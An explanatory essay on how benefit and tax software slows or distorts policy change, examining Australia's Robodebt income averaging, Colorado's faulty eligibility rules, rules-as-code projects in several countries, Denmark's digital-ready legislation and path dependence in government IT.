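Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's account of how the scheme calculated debts. Australian law based each benefit payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings as they went along. The tax office held the total that each employer had paid over a longer period, which could be a whole financial year. The software compared this total with the earnings the recipient had reported. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the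 fortnights in the period. It then recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the average was high enough to reduce the benefit.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in half a year, or $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. Spread over 26 fortnights, her pay looks like $1,000 every fortnight:

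| Each fortnight | While working (13 fortnights) | While on benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None, as she made no claim | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $450 |

She owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850 of the $6,500 she received. The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the debt to $6,435.

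If her employer had reported the dates she worked, the software would have spread her pay over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to state the financial year. Even exact dates would not have been enough for casual workers, whose hours change from week to week. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, points out in Austaxpolicy that the method worked especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

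The analysts in the heating allowance example faced a similar choice when they decided how to count the cleaner's pay. Their statute did not specify a method, whereas Australian law already did.

### A new policy without a new law

The agency had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Robodebt treated it as evidence of a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise:

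| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 20,000 a year, chosen for the strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years |
| Who gathered the evidence | A compliance officer, who checked the file and contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer | The recipient |
| Use of averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient offered no acceptable alternative |
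| Role of staff | They decided whether a debt existed | As small as possible |

Under the earlier method, an officer could have resolved the woman's case with a phone call. Under Robodebt she had to prove what she had earned up to five years before, although the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business. Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people contacted the agency. The agency could therefore expect to average the incomes of many people who did not know it had asked them for information.

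These changes shifted the burden of proof from the state to the citizen, a step that a legislature would normally debate. In late 2014 the policy department's lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 still said that the plan would need legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes.

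By 3 March the proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The inquiry noted that a lawful version would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. It thought a bill to do this would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public. The government avoided that debate by changing the software instead of the law.

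### Why the warnings did not stop it

Lawyers gave the first warning, but it failed because the people who approved the scheme did not see it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the conduct of six people referred by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). It found that one official had intentionally misled the policy department while the cabinet submission was being prepared. Later legal advice was not always finalised. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments finalise any draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

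Front-line staff had less opportunity to correct mistakes than before. The agency left its compliance division's phone number off the first letters so that people would respond online, and it told compliance officers to send people back to the website. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the agency also hired temporary workers who lacked the expertise to handle enquiries. Permanent staff could still tell managers that the debts were wrong. But the Royal Commission recommended an open process for staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it, which suggests that the agency had no reliable one.

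Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and Community Legal Centres Australia notes that many of the tribunal's first-tier decisions rejected income averaging. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the agency could cancel that debt and go on averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important first-tier decisions and making sure senior officials saw them. Without publication, a recipient's lawyer might not know whether anyone else had already won on the same point.

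Public criticism had more effect, but only for a few months. By the end of 2016, shortly after the full online launch, people were questioning whether the debts were accurate and whether averaging was legal. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought "they can't possibly have done that". The agency paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, also opened an inquiry.

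Officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice together with a newer opinion that supported the scheme. They falsely said that the plan had changed since the first advice. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, and said it had too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

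The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, about five years after its own lawyers had first objected.

### What it cost to undo

The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. According to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024), in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

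That settlement did not take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and the victims' lawyers went back to court. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved a further $548.5 million in June 2026. That sum includes $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had originally expected from the whole package.

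In September 2026 the government announced legislation to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the exemption, a payment for wrongly calculated income could count as income and reduce a victim's benefit. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the money should reach victims before the end of the year.

### Did the software keep the scheme going?

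There is a good argument that officials and ministers kept Robodebt going and that the software only made it easy to do so. None of the warnings failed because the code was hard to change. The agency paused the system within months of the full launch, and its successor, Services Australia, lists several versions under different names between 2015 and 2019. Averaging survived these revisions because the agency kept it. The government stopped using the method within about two months of accepting that it was unlawful, while the Dutch government has taken far longer to replace its wealth tax.

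The unlawful rule didn't depend on full automation. In a manual version that the agency ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* also blames politicians, accusing ministers in the government of the time of dismissing or ignoring repeated concerns for almost five years. The Prime Minister's party was then in opposition and would be expected to say this, but the Royal Commission also described public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings.

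Lowering the cost of a policy can determine whether it happens at all. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, the agency would have needed about 43 years to review the first 866,857. It could have hired thousands of officers, but their salaries would have consumed much of the expected savings. Those officers would also have seen the files, and some would probably have objected to sending debt notices they could see were wrong.

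The government also had a financial reason to keep the scheme. It had counted the expected savings in its budget and later extended the scheme to more financial years, so admitting the mistake would have left a budget gap to fill. The software did much to make Robodebt possible on this scale, but the people who hid or ignored the legal problem are mainly responsible for how long it lasted.

### Colorado's nine hundred wrong rules

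Software can also keep an unlawful rule in force when nobody wants the rule. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, documents this in Colorado, which launched a new eligibility system for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits in September 2004. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. It refused Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that had no basis in law. It denied food stamps to people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law, and gave them to some ineligible students.

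Citron blames the translation of law into code. Programmers often know little about benefits policy and may simplify a rule that has many exceptions. Federal law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps but had six exceptions, some of which referred to further exceptions. A programmer who encoded only the three-month limit would have unintentionally created a new, harsher policy. No legislature had voted for Colorado's rules or chosen to end children's Medicaid coverage over their parents' paperwork.

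About 2.9 percent of the state's food stamp decisions were wrong before the launch, and 7.4 percent were wrong a year later, compared with 5.5 percent nationally. A newspaper reported the problem affecting cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007. Officials faced lawsuits and heavy pressure to fix the system, so they had much less reason than the officials behind Robodebt to protect its mistakes.

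Citron's count seems to come from the state's notes on corrections, which suggests that programmers fixed about 30 rules a month. So programmers could change individual rules, and the delay was probably due more to how many were wrong and which ones the state fixed first.

Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, yet hundreds of thousands of errors got through. Citron attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of checking it. But some workers clearly knew the computer was wrong, because they entered fictitious data to get the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. The workarounds kept some people on benefits, but they also put false information in the records and could have made the faulty rules harder to detect.

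### Would Citron's remedies have stopped Robodebt?

Citron proposed several ways to prevent or expose wrong rules. They would have differed in how much they helped in Australia:

| Remedy | Likely effect on Robodebt |
|---|---|
| Record the facts and rules behind every decision | Recipients could have seen that the software had averaged their pay |
| Train hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain any reliance on the computer | Little, since even a well-run hearing settled only one person's debt |
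| Publish the source code | Outside experts could have confirmed the error early |
| Test the software on cases written by independent policy experts | A person who worked for half the year would have exposed the error before launch |
| Let the public comment on design and testing through review boards | Welfare groups could have objected before launch |
| Avoid automating policies that have not gone through public rulemaking | Officials would have had to propose averaging openly |

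Most of these remedies work by giving information to people outside the agency. Some of the officials in charge of Robodebt already knew about the legal problem, so a failed test that only they saw might have changed nothing. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms, and that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions.

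Better hearings alone would not have been enough. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) notes that individual challenges to benefit decisions do little to fix systemic problems. The Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw reached a similar conclusion decades ago and urged agencies to adopt quality assurance systems, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). An agency following that advice might have checked a random sample of the debts it raised against real payslips, and a few hundred cases would have shown how often averaging was wrong.

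Agencies still bought systems they couldn't explain after Citron's warning. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes an algorithm that Arkansas adopted in 2016 to set hours of home care. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems", and officials admitted in court that they did not know how it worked.

Engstrom is more cautious about new safeguards. He argues that automation corrects errors as well as causing them, and that well-meant procedures can weaken a government that already struggles to act. He also complains that critics keep returning to the worst cases. Robodebt is one of those, so it isn't evidence of how often automated rules are unlawful.

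His concern about procedure also applies to reform, because a lawful reform would take longer too if every change to an encoded rule required public comment and a board's review. Tests are less likely to delay reform. They take work to write, but an agency can rerun them with little effort whenever the law changes, as Citron recommended, and find out within hours whether a new rule has broken an old one.

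## Rules as code: publishing law in a form that computers can run

Citron and the Robodebt Royal Commission wanted agencies to publish the rules in their software so that outsiders could find mistakes. Rules as code goes further by having the government publish an official, machine-readable version of a rule, ideally drafted together with the legal text. Supporters hope agencies could then load each reform into their systems instead of translating it from scratch, so the software would lag less behind the law.

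### How it differs from what agencies already do

Tax and benefit agencies have been writing the law into software for decades. Usually parliament passes an act, and the agency's analysts and programmers then work out in private what it requires. Anyone else who needs the same rule, such as a payroll company or a charity with a benefits calculator, repeats the work and may reach a different answer.

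Digital Government Hub's *Envisioning a Rules as Code Approach by the US Federal Government* (2022) describes a different arrangement for American benefits, in which federal policy staff and developers would write the eligibility code together and publish it beside the regulation, with a plain-language outline of the logic. States, cities and service providers could then use it. If CMS had done this for the Medicaid work requirement, dozens of states could have started from the same code. They would still have had to wait for CMS to finish it, and they would still have needed data on how many hours people worked. A mistake in the code could have reached every state at once, but one shared set of tests might have caught the household error in Medicaid renewals.

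Supporters disagree about how far to go, according to the Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP) in Jersey's legislative drafting office. A minority want the code to be the law, with the English text generated from it. Most want parliament to keep enacting ordinary text and to give the code only explanatory status. Many people now work on coding old statutes, but CRLP thinks the best time to code a law is before it passes, when drafters can still correct it.

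In CRLP's own version, the drafting office would publish only the logical structure of an act, meaning its conditions and the "and", "or" and "not" that connect them. For the rules on how banks vet customers, the responsible ministry would then add its interpretation, the regulator its guidance, and each bank its own procedures. Each layer adds assumptions that a court might reject, so it helps to keep the layers separate.

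Each coded rule would also cite the section of law it came from. When parliament amended that section, a developer could look up which lines of code depend on it. That alone would have been a big improvement on the old Dutch tax and child benefit systems.

### A new rate in one line

Here is the imaginary heating allowance in pseudocode, a structured form of English that programmers use to set out logic before they write a real program:

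```
PARAMETER income_limit                     (section 1)
    from 1 January 2026: 1500

PARAMETER monthly_amount                   (section 1)
    from 1 January 2026: 60

RULE income(person, month)                 (regulation 1)
    wages(person, month) + pensions(person, month)

RULE heating_allowance(person, month)      (section 1)
    IF   person is an adult resident in month
    AND  income(person, month) is at most income_limit(month)
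    THEN pay monthly_amount(month) to person
    ELSE pay nothing
```

The last rule contains no dollar figures. It looks up the limit and the amount for the month in question. If the legislature raises the limit to $1,700 from January 2027, a developer adds one line and leaves the old one in place:

```
PARAMETER income_limit                     (section 1, as amended)
    from 1 January 2026: 1500
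    from 1 January 2027: 1700
```

A woman with $1,600 a month gets nothing for December 2026 and $60 for January 2027. If she appeals the December refusal in March, the program still applies the $1,500 limit, because it uses the month of the claim rather than the current date.

A well-designed private system can use dated parameters too, so they are not an advantage specific to rules as code. But publication lets the charity and the payroll company take the new line from the same official source on the same day.

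### A reform the code did not foresee

Now suppose that from January 2028 the legislature wants to count the income of the whole household. The developer cannot do this by adding a line to the existing rule, which takes a person as its starting point:

```
RULE heating_allowance(person, month)      (old section 1)
    applies until 31 December 2027
    ... text as before ...

RULE heating_allowance(household, month)   (new section 1)
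    applies from 1 January 2028
    IF   household includes an adult resident in month
    AND  household_income(household, month) is at most income_limit(month)
    THEN pay monthly_amount(month) to payee(household, month)
    ELSE pay nothing

RULE household_income(household, month)
    add up income(member, month) for everyone in members(household, month)

RULE members(household, month)
    UNDECIDED: lodgers? grown-up children? a partner who leaves mid-month?

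RULE payee(household, month)
    UNDECIDED: which of two claimants?
```

The old rule has to stay, because the agency will be hearing appeals about 2027 for some time. The definition of a person's income and both parameters also stay, although the $1,700 limit is much harsher when applied to joint income. A couple who earn $1,000 and $900 currently receive $60 each. Under the new rule, they would lose all $120 because their joint income is $1,900.

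If drafters write this code before the vote, legislators can see that loss and decide whether they meant it. They can also settle the two undecided points themselves instead of leaving them to an agency's analysts.

But most of the work lies outside the published code. Every program that uses the old rule has to supply a household instead of a person. The agency still has to change its forms, database and letters, and collect the missing facts. Rules as code makes the new logic quicker to write and check, but that was probably not the slowest part of this reform.

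New Zealand's rates rebate scheme, which dates from 1973, refunds up to $620 a year of the local property tax that low-income homeowners pay. In 2018 parliament extended it to residents of retirement villages by treating them as if they were ratepayers. The Service Innovation Lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* suggests that legislators did this because the rebate could be calculated in the same way. But the residents deal with different people and supply different information from homeowners, so the scheme now needed two separate processes.

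### What the projects built

The Service Innovation Lab, a government team, was studying that scheme as part of a three-week trial called Better Rules in early 2018. CRLP traces the rules as code movement to this trial. The core group had nine people, including policy analysts, legal drafters, business rules specialists from Inland Revenue and a software developer on loan from a private company. They took parts of two existing acts, mapped the concepts and the decisions that each required, then wrote legal text, pseudocode and software from the same map. For the rates rebate, they covered the three most important sections.

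The group had more trouble with the other act, on holidays. It entitles employees to four weeks of paid leave a year but does not clearly define a "week" for someone with irregular hours, so employers and payroll software have to work it out. In under three weeks, the group went from coding the act to redesigning its leave entitlement, using a possible link they had noticed with the family tax credits. They left the new draft out of their report because they had not fully explored the idea and nobody had asked them to reform the act.

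The Service Innovation Lab concluded that mixed teams working this way could deliver policy faster and respond better to change. It based this forecast on mapping how policy moves from ministers to services. It had not taken a bill through parliament or timed an amendment. It also found that laws written without code in mind are difficult to code, and that some legislation is unsuitable for coding.

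France had started earlier. In 2011, people inside the French government began developing OpenFisca, free software for modelling taxes and benefits. It stores parameters with their dates, as in the heating allowance example. The National Assembly's LexImpact service, launched in 2019, uses OpenFisca to let members of parliament change the income tax rules on screen and see the effect on sample households. That helps them design a reform, but the tax office calculates real bills with separate software, which someone still has to change. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* describes another French project, the programming language Catala. A lawyer and a programmer work together and put each piece of code next to the legal text it applies.

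Australia ran the largest of these trials. GovCMS, the government's shared platform for websites, worked with 13 agencies on 16 prototypes over 18 months in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Rules as Code (RaC)*. Developers wrote the rules in OpenFisca. The prototypes included an eligibility checker for hearing services, an estimator of final entitlements for parliamentary staff and a tool that tells importers whether they need a permit for tobacco (GovCMS, 2025). All were narrow in scope, and most took about two months.

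GovCMS made the approach available for live services on 27 August 2026, according to The Drop Times' *GovCMS Makes Rules as Code Available in Production*. The first live tool, which GovCMS calls "simple in scope", checks whether an agency is eligible to join GovCMS. GovCMS's announcement does not mention any of the 16 prototypes going live. Such tools do not make binding decisions, according to GovCMS's *Rules as Code Examples*, so an agency that adopts one will have to update both the tool and its payment system after a reform.

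None of this shows whether later reforms became faster. Three weeks was too short to find out in New Zealand, and GovCMS's account of its programme gives the number of agencies and prototypes but not how long any later change took. It would be useful to record when each amendment reached the published code and when it reached the system that pays people. If amendments reached the code sooner but the payment system no sooner, claimants could find out earlier what they were owed but would still be paid late.

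The Dutch tax authority goes further in one respect by using coded rules to calculate what people owe. According to Diver, it writes them in RegelSpraak, a language that resembles ordinary Dutch, partly to make annual budget changes easier. But its income tax systems still depended on Cool:Gen in 2024, and RegelSpraak does little to help reforms that also depend on that obsolete software.

### Fixing one reading of the law

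The main legal objection is that code also freezes how the law is interpreted. Mireille Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that code "freezes the future" because a programmer has to remove every ambiguity before the program can run. A statute can say "reasonable" and leave a court to apply the word to events nobody foresaw. Legislators who enact code decide in advance how to interpret and apply the law, which in a constitutional state is partly the courts' job. Programmers can add branches for more circumstances, but only for those they think of.

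Rules as code could make it faster to amend a law but slower to put a court's new interpretation into practice. Suppose the heating allowance counts household income, and a court rules that flatmates who split the bills are not a household. The text of the act stays the same. Caseworkers could follow the judgment the next morning, at least roughly, but in an automated agency someone first has to rewrite the code that defines household members.

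Diver, who worked on Hildebrandt's research project, points out that judges give their rulings in ordinary language, so a programmer, probably employed by the government, would have to interpret each ruling to do that rewriting. If nobody does, the old code keeps producing answers that look official. People may also find it harder to question a program than a human adviser. Diver cites research by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, which found that Universal Credit's software departed from the regulations in places and left staff without workarounds they might have used, such as taking some claims early. He concludes that code should never have legal effect.

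CRLP largely agrees with him about legal effect and denies that rules as code requires anything else. If the code is only explanatory, the courts still interpret the text. The code also doesn't have to automate decisions. Where a statute calls for judgment, the program can stop and prompt a person for an answer, then use it to choose the next question. For a rule about self-defence, for instance, the person would enter whether the jury accepts that the force was reasonable.

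That answers much of the objection, but it limits how the code can be used. CRLP's code covers only the text of an act and leaves out case law and general legal principles, so an agency could not simply load it and start paying people. The more the official code leaves out, the more private translation is needed after a reform, and the less time the agency saves.

The other reply is that coding exposes ambiguity early enough to deal with it. Jason Morris, who created a coding tool called Blawx, describes the steps in *Rules as Code, ?, Profit*, a post on his gauntlet173 blog. A team encodes its reading of a draft law and writes tests for the results it expects. When a test fails, the team finds out whether the fault lies in the test, the code or the draft. It can then simulate the law's effects, which may show that the policy itself doesn't work. GovCMS's *Turning policy in to logic* reports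 that translating policy into code "often exposes ambiguities and gaps", and gives "spouse" and "work week" as examples of terms that agencies should define early.

If someone had coded the heating allowance while the bill was before the legislature, legislators could have decided how to count the cleaner's two-weekly pay, rather than the agency's analysts. Automating a benefit fixes one reading of the law whether or not the agency publishes the code. For automated benefits, Diver and Hildebrandt's concern is therefore a better argument against secret code than against published code.

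Exposing ambiguity early could also make some reforms harder to pass. Replying to Hildebrandt in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, Sileno (2024) points out that legislators sometimes leave a text vague on purpose to avoid committing themselves. A coalition that agrees to count "household" income might fall apart if it had to decide whether lodgers belong to the household. Sileno proposes assuming that encoded rules will often be wrong, and building in ways for people to appeal and for courts to overrule the program. His paper develops the concept but does not test it on a working benefit system.

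The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. In his chapter, Diver welcomes tools that help drafters check the logic of a bill, and he later joined CRLP's team. He and Hildebrandt mainly oppose using code to decide cases, which is also the use that would speed up reform the most.

### Rules that anyone can edit

Companies have long sold business rules engines, which keep an organisation's rules separate from the rest of its software so that policy staff can supposedly change the rules without programmers. If this worked for benefits, a reform might not have to wait in the implementation queue.

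HealthCare.gov, the American website for buying health insurance, had such an engine when its launch failed in 2013. *Stop your (business rules) engines!*, a blog post by Ad Hoc, a contractor whose engineers helped rescue the site, says the team had to take the system offline to change rules safely, and each update involved a file of several gigabytes. The post argues that rules never stay separate for long. They start to depend on databases and other parts of the program, until nobody can safely change one rule without testing everything. When Ad Hoc rebuilt the site's tool for comparing insurance plans, it wrote the rules in ordinary code and checked the results against the old system's on a large set of plans and households that policy experts had chosen.

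In *Rules Engine*, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2009) described similar failures and wrote that letting business staff specify the rules themselves "rarely works out in practice". Each rule may make sense alone, but the result of one can trigger another, so a small change can have effects that no one expected. British officials feared the same thing when they considered raising a single benefit rate in March 2020.

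This evidence is thin. Fowler says that the cases he has seen are not a valid statistical sample, and Ad Hoc makes money from the kind of programming it recommends. BRCommunity's *A Realistic View of Business Rules Engines* defends the engines, saying that their value lies in helping business and IT staff work together and that critics are wrong to judge them by whether users can write their own applications. For a reformer, though, this defense leaves the main problem in place, because the change still has to wait for IT staff.

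OpenFisca is a rules engine as well, though developers did the coding in the Australian trials. GovCMS says agencies can update the rules independently of the website people see. That should work for a new rate, but a reform like the one for retirement villages needs new questions, so the website has to change too. Researchers have also begun testing whether language models can translate policy into code, as in the Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*.

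### Denmark's digital-ready laws

Laws are hard to code when they weren't written for it, so a government can try drafting new ones with coding in mind. In January 2018 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready" from July of that year. The Agency for Digitisation's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation* sets out seven principles. Laws remain ordinary text, but they should be simple, use objective criteria where no professional judgment is needed, and borrow their definitions from existing public registers. Ministries must also assess how each bill would affect IT systems and whether the timetable leaves enough time to adapt them.

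An assessment of this kind might have shown Congress that its timetable for the Medicaid work requirement was too tight. The principles also raise Diver's worry that legislators will stop proposing policies that don't suit a computer. Suppose Denmark introduced the heating allowance. The principles favour a rule that counts everyone at one address, which would be relatively quick to automate because the civil register already holds people's addresses. A rule that counts only people who share their expenses might be fairer to lodgers, but it would need information that no register holds.

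The agreement protects discretion in areas such as child welfare and support for marginalised people. Elsewhere, the Agency for Digitisation's *What is digital-ready legislation?* explicitly presses politicians to consider whether an exception is worth the trouble of implementing. Officials are supposed to warn them that exceptions "may be politically desirable now" but could later make the law more expensive and risky to run.

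The Agency for Digitisation's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) presents several laws as successes, and in two of them parliament changed people's legal position to suit automation. One restricts polluting diesel vehicles in city zones. Cameras read number plates and check them against the vehicle register, which shows who owns a vehicle but not who was driving it. Parliament therefore made the owner liable unless the driver accepts responsibility, so that enforcement could be almost fully automatic. Robodebt also shifted a burden onto citizens to make automation possible, but the Danish government made its change through a bill that opponents could read and vote against.

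The other law dealt with debts to the state. Authorities had recorded millions of them inconsistently, and checking each by hand would have taken enormous effort. Parliament allowed the tax ministry to apply standard assumptions where the data were doubtful, and it postponed when these debts would expire. The law itself was part of the problem. Olsen, in *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone*, lists different interest rates, time limits, fees and rights of appeal for different types of debt. Making those uniform could help debtors as well as programmers, whereas extending the life of a doubtful debt mainly helps the state.

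It is harder to tell how often the policy changes a bill. A central secretariat commented on 218 of the 519 bills in the first two parliamentary sessions. In the second session, more than half of the officials who answered a survey said they had amended their bill as a result, up from about a quarter in the first. These figures don't distinguish clarifying a definition from dropping an exception, and they leave out ideas that politicians gave up before anyone wrote a draft.

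So far the policy seems to be applied too late to shape most political decisions. Three-quarters of the senior officials interviewed said it had not been possible to map the effects on implementation early in the political process. The percentages suggest that only about eight people answered, but their account is plausible, because party leaders often settle a deal under time pressure and leave the drafting until later. This timing limits the danger that software will dictate policy, but it also limits the benefit, because the structural changes are already in the deal when drafting begins.

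Old law is another obstacle. About five of those eight officials said their ministries had done no systematic review of existing legislation. Many new bills build on older acts, and the Agency for Digitisation's *New legislation enables responsible digitisation to an increasing degree* says that these unreviewed laws make it harder to draft digital-ready ones. The evaluation asked whether the policy had protected citizens' rights, made the public sector more efficient and made everyday life easier, so it could not show whether later reforms took less time.

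Simple, objective laws are probably easier to amend when parliament wants a different rate or threshold. Restoring professional judgment to a benefit after parliament has removed it could be harder. If the agency no longer employs people who can exercise that judgment, a later parliament will have to pay for new staff and training as well as new software.

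## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nine attempts to change policy, in five countries, ran into software in very different conditions:

| Change sought | Type of change | Who controlled the code | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment supplement matched to wages, 2020 | Structural | Each state | Six to eight months, by the states' estimate | Congress paid a flat $600 a week instead |
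| Extra £20 a week on Universal Credit, 2020 | Parameter | The department's in-house team | Ten days | Paid |
| Extra £20 a week on older British benefits, 2020 | Parameter | The same department, on much older systems | About a year, until the next annual update | Never paid |
| Dutch tax on actual investment returns | Structural | The tax authority | Four years so far | Planned for 2029 |
| New Zealand child support formula | Structural | The tax agency | Two years | Went ahead without some parts |
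| New Zealand FamilyBoost payment, 2024 | Structural | The tax agency, using a commercial package | About six months from announcement to first claims | Launched in a simpler form |
| Medicaid work requirement | Structural | States and their contractors | Up to six months in some states | Due in January 2027 |
| End of Robodebt's income averaging | Close to a parameter change | The benefits agency | About five years after the first legal warning | Stopped in 2019 |
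| Correction of Colorado's rule on cancer patients | Probably a small structural change | The state | 22 months after a newspaper reported it | Corrected in 2007 |

Parameter changes are usually quicker than structural ones, but there are big exceptions. Raising the older British benefits needed only new values in a table, but it never happened. Families could claim FamilyBoost within months, even though it was an entirely new scheme. The condition of the software mattered at least as much as the type of change.

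Software comes closest to fully explaining the delays for the wage-matched supplement and the older British benefits in March 2020. It explains the other delays much less well, because politicians redesigned the Dutch tax and the child support formula partway through, the federal Medicaid rules came late, and officials and ministers kept Robodebt going.

Few of these reforms failed outright. More often, a government went ahead with a cruder version. Congress paid everyone the same sum, New Zealand's parents had to upload invoices, and British ministers gave £20 to everyone on Universal Credit instead of only to people who had just lost work. A count of only the blocked reforms would miss all three.

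### What a place in the queue costs

Suppose a reform is worth *b* a year and is expected to last *T* years. It waits *w* years in the implementation queue and costs *C* to build. Its net value is:

*b*(*T* − *w*) − *C*

Suppose, hypothetically, that a reform would bring in $10 million a year over the next five years and cost $20 million to program. Its net value is $30 million if it starts at once. If it starts three years late, its net value is zero, because the two remaining years only cover the cost of programming.

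Other invented reforms with the same $20 million cost fare differently:

| Reform | Value with no wait | Value after three years | Longest wait it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year for 5 years | $30 million | $0 | 3 years |
| $5 million a year for 5 years | $5 million | −$10 million | 1 year |
| $10 million a year for 3 years | $10 million | −$20 million | 1 year |
| $10 million a year for 20 years | $180 million | $150 million | 18 years |

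The last column is *T* − *C*/*b*. Small and short-lived reforms fail first because they have the least time to recover the cost of building them. The $600 supplement is an extreme case because the wait for a wage-matched version was longer than the supplement lasted, so it didn't matter how much better that version would have been.

The formula assumes that a wait shortens the reform's life instead of just postponing it. This is true of an emergency measure with a fixed end date, and roughly true of a policy that the next government will repeal. A reform that is meant to be permanent loses only a small part of its value in a wait of a few years, although the loss can still be large in absolute terms. The Dutch treasury loses so much each year that it would have been worth paying far more for the programming if money could have shortened the wait. (The lost tax stays with investors, so the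 country as a whole does not lose it.)

The same arithmetic gives ministers a reason to prefer parameter changes. Suppose a minister could get half the benefit of the first reform, $5 million a year, by adjusting a rate for $1 million with no wait. Over five years this is worth $24 million after costs. The full reform is worth more only if it can start within about seven months, so a minister who expects a year's wait can reasonably choose the weaker policy.

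*C* also leaves out the cost of delaying other reforms. If programmers spend six months on one project while four reforms worth $10 million a year each are waiting, the delay costs another $20 million, which won't appear in the project's budget. An agency that counts only the programming cost of each reform will take on too many urgent changes and do too little modernisation, as the Dutch tax authority did for years.

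### When earlier choices make later ones expensive

The cost of building a reform depends partly on what earlier governments built. The best-known example of such path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. In the 1870s the QWERTY layout reduced jams between the metal bars that struck the paper. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, when rival designs that could avoid the jams in other ways were already appearing. But typists then learned touch typing on QWERTY machines, so employers bought those machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Rival manufacturers had switched to QWERTY by about 1900, because it was cheap to rearrange the keys and expensive to retrain the typists.

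In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) says the essential feature is that switching to a once plausible alternative becomes harder over time. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the second draw is two in three, and if that one is red too, the chance rises to three in four. Nobody can predict the final mix, but the early draws largely determine it.

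American unemployment benefits may have followed a similar course. States could probably reuse their code from the flat increase in 2009 to pay the $600 supplement in 2020, and the later $300 supplement was also flat. Each flat payment made the next one easier, but matching payments to wages remained as hard as before.

Pierson lists four conditions, taken from the economist W. Brian Arthur, that make this kind of lock-in likely. Setting up a technology is expensive, people get better at using it, it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people choose it because they expect it to become the standard. Benefit and tax systems meet at least the first three, since employers, banks and payroll companies adapt their software to the government's.

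Old software is unusual, though, because people's knowledge of it eventually shrinks. As experts in COBOL or Cool:Gen retire, both keeping and replacing the system become more expensive. Eventually replacement becomes the cheaper choice, as seems to have happened at New Zealand's tax agency in the 2010s. Pierson quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi, who compares path dependence to climbing a tree. A climber tends to follow the branch she started on, but she can move to another, and has to if hers dies.

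The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that lock-in does much harm, arguing that if a better option exists, somebody can usually make money by switching to it. Pierson replies that this remedy is much weaker in politics, where there is less competition and politicians have shorter time horizons. A tax agency with bad software does not lose taxpayers to a rival agency, and the minister who pays for a replacement may have left office before it works.

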